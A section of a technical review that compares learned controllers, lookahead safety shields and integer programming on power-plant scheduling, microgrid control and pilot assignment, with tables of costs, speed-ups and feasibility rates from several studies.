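The most similar method in control is model predictive shielding. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes it as using a planner to look for a backup plan that returns the system to a known safe region. The first version balanced a pole on a moving cart in a simulation without randomness. A later version samples random outcomes, and another looks for the backup plan with the highest reward. Agent-C is the most similar safeguard for language-model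 agents, but it uses an SMT solver, and its tests did not isolate the effect of looking ahead.

Pramita and O'Sullivan measured the effect of lookahead more cleanly, though without a learned controller. After an integer program had chosen which plants to run, a separate method set each plant's output. Plants can raise their output only gradually, so they sometimes have to start before demand rises. A method that considered one hour at a time met demand in 80 of the 100 test cases. One that solved a linear program for the next four hours met it in all 100. Both used the same plants, so the difference came from how they set the outputs.

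A six-hour version performed worse than the four-hour one. It assumed that the plants now running would keep running, an assumption that becomes less accurate further ahead. A longer horizon therefore helps only if the model of the later steps is good enough.

*Reinforcement Learning and Mixed-Integer Programming for Power Plant Scheduling* (O'Malley, de Mars and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that apparently reached a dead end. On a windy day, it switched off large plants that could not restart for several hours, and the remaining plants could not meet the evening peak in demand. A version that simulated the next half-hour for each likely action made the same mistake. The schedules cost more than five times as much as those from integer programming.

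Switching off the plants broke no constraint at the time, because the minimum time before a restart only limits later decisions. If meeting demand had been a hard constraint, a lookahead check that covered the evening could have rejected the decision. This example is a single selected day, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

### Should the program control instead?

A designer who can write the program for a lookahead check already has a model of the problem and a solver. Adding an objective would let the program choose the actions itself, so the learned controller may seem unnecessary. In power-plant scheduling, the evidence mostly supports this objection.

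#### Power plants

O'Malley and colleagues compared the two approaches on 40 test days with uncertain wind and demand. One integer program kept a fixed reserve, and the other planned for 13 scenarios. The table gives the total cost in millions of dollars:

| Plants | Learned policy | Learned policy with one-step lookahead | Program with fixed reserve | Scenario program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.07 | 24.94 | 16.58 | 15.86 |
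| 30 | 61.26 | 54.95 | 49.28 | 47.22 |
| 50 | 162.26 | 100.66 | 81.94 | 78.62 |

A few very bad days account for much of the difference. The learned policy's median cost was 4% above the scenario program's with 10 plants and 44% above it with 50. Its worst day cost 13 times as much according to one part of the paper and 21 times as much according to another. The controllers date from 2022, so gaps of this size may no longer be typical.

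The learned policy took at most 2 seconds, while the programs had a limit of 10 minutes. With 50 plants, 18 of the 40 scenario programs reached that limit. Even then, the solver's best schedule was within 0.23% of the optimum for its scenarios.

O'Malley and colleagues also combined the methods. The learned policy produced eight different starting schedules, the solver improved them in parallel, and a detailed simulation selected the cheapest. With 50 plants, this saved about $110,000 a year. The abstract gives the saving as 0.3% of total operating costs, but the figures in the paper imply 0.3% of the extra cost caused by uncertainty, or roughly 0.015% of the total.

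Pramita and O'Sullivan's more recent results narrow the gap. They found that agents trained from scratch ran about twice as many plants as necessary, largely because each plant's setting was partly random during training and running spare plants protected against accidental shutdowns. A policy that first imitated the integer program and then learned cautiously from its own results produced schedules that cost only 2.6% more than the optimum. It took 0.12 seconds to produce a schedule, compared with a median of 52 seconds for the solver, but met demand in only 71% of the test cases.

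The policy was more useful as a guide for the solver. When it was confident that a plant should be off in a given hour, the program fixed that variable at zero and optimised the rest:

| What decides which plants to fix as off | Speed-up | Average extra cost | Worst extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautiously trained policy, strict threshold | 3.8 times | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| Cautiously trained policy, loose threshold | 8.5 times | 0.25% | 5.5% |
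| Policy trained only by imitation, strict threshold | 5.7 times | 0.23% | 27.9% |
| Simple cost rule, medium margin | 8.1 times | 3.46% | 30.3% |

A lookahead check could use the same method to find plans faster. Fixing variables restricts the search, so the check could falsely reject a choice but not falsely accept one.

These tests assumed perfect knowledge of future demand, wind and sunshine. Pramita and O'Sullivan point out that this favours the program and doesn't reward a controller for reacting to events. In the ship-loading study, demand was uncertain, and the learned controllers earned more than the scenario program and responded far faster.

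#### A microgrid

A learned controller can also make the yes-or-no decisions and leave the rest to a solver. Oliveira da Silva, Dabiri and De Schutter tested this on a simulated local electricity network in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control with Applications to Microgrids* (2025). A neural network decides when to buy or sell power, charge or discharge the battery, and run each generator. Fixing those decisions leaves only a linear program, which sets the amounts of power.

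They trained the network on Dutch demand and renewable generation from 2022, with artificial prices, and tested it on 3,000 starting states with data from 2021. These are the results for a 24-hour plan in half-hour steps:

| Who makes the yes-or-no decisions | Extra cost | No feasible amounts of power | Slowest answer, relative to full program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Network trained by reinforcement | 0.76% | 1.1% | about 1/16 |
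| Network trained by imitation | 0.18% | 9.4% | about 1/16 |

If these rates held in operation, with a new plan every half-hour, the reinforcement-trained network would fail about once every two days and the imitation-trained one four or five times a day. When a network's yes-or-no decisions fail, others may still give the microgrid a feasible plan. Oliveira da Silva and colleagues suggest trying the network's next choice or, if there is time, solving the full program.

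Imitation brought the network closer to the lowest cost but made it less reliable, as Pramita and O'Sullivan also found. A network trained only to copy optimal decisions never learns which mistakes make a plan infeasible.

The microgrid doesn't need the faster method. Oliveira da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the half-hour between decisions is long compared with the program's average solving time. They argue that a neural network and a linear program run in a more predictable time, which matters more for larger systems.

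#### Flight crews

*NICE* (Kenworthy, Nayak and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest case for keeping a learned component. They assigned pilots to a military squadron's flights, using data on 87 pilots. A good schedule leaves each pilot enough time between flights that a delay doesn't force further changes.

Used alone, the learned scheduler fills one position at a time and can reach a point where no pilot is eligible for the next one. NICE avoids this by using the scheduler only to score each pilot for each position. An integer program then finds the valid schedule with the highest total score.

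Kenworthy and colleagues delayed half of the flights that had not yet left and counted how many assignments had to change. The figures are averages over up to 100 runs:

| Method | Normal week | Twice as many flights |
|---|---|---|
| Learned scheduler alone | 27.1 | 51.2 |
| Integer program with the rules only | 1.16 | 5.01 |
| NICE | 0.67 | 3.17 |
| Integer program that maximises time between flights | 0 | no schedule within 90 minutes |

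In a normal week, the program with the full objective produced perfect schedules in less than a second, so learning was unnecessary. With twice as many flights, it failed to produce any schedule. NICE, which had the same constraints but a simpler objective, took less than two seconds. A designer may therefore be able to check feasibility in time even when optimising the real goal takes too long.

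The averages for the learned scheduler leave out every run in which it reached a dead end, so they understate its problems. They also don't show how many of those dead ends a lookahead check would have prevented.

#### Dividing the work

In all four studies, the integer program was better at satisfying constraints. It also gave the best results when it had an accurate objective and enough time. The learned component was better at responding quickly and at approximating goals that made the program too slow. A shield needs a model of the constraints but not a full model of what makes one valid action better than another, so it can suit problems where the constraints are clear and the goal is hard to write down.

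If the program alone matches the shielded controller's reward within the time limit, the designer can remove the controller. If the program is too slow or optimises the wrong goal, the designer must choose between a shield and a design like NICE. A shield lets the controller act unless its choice leads to a dead end, while NICE lets the program weigh the controller's preferences across the whole schedule. None of these studies compared the two designs.
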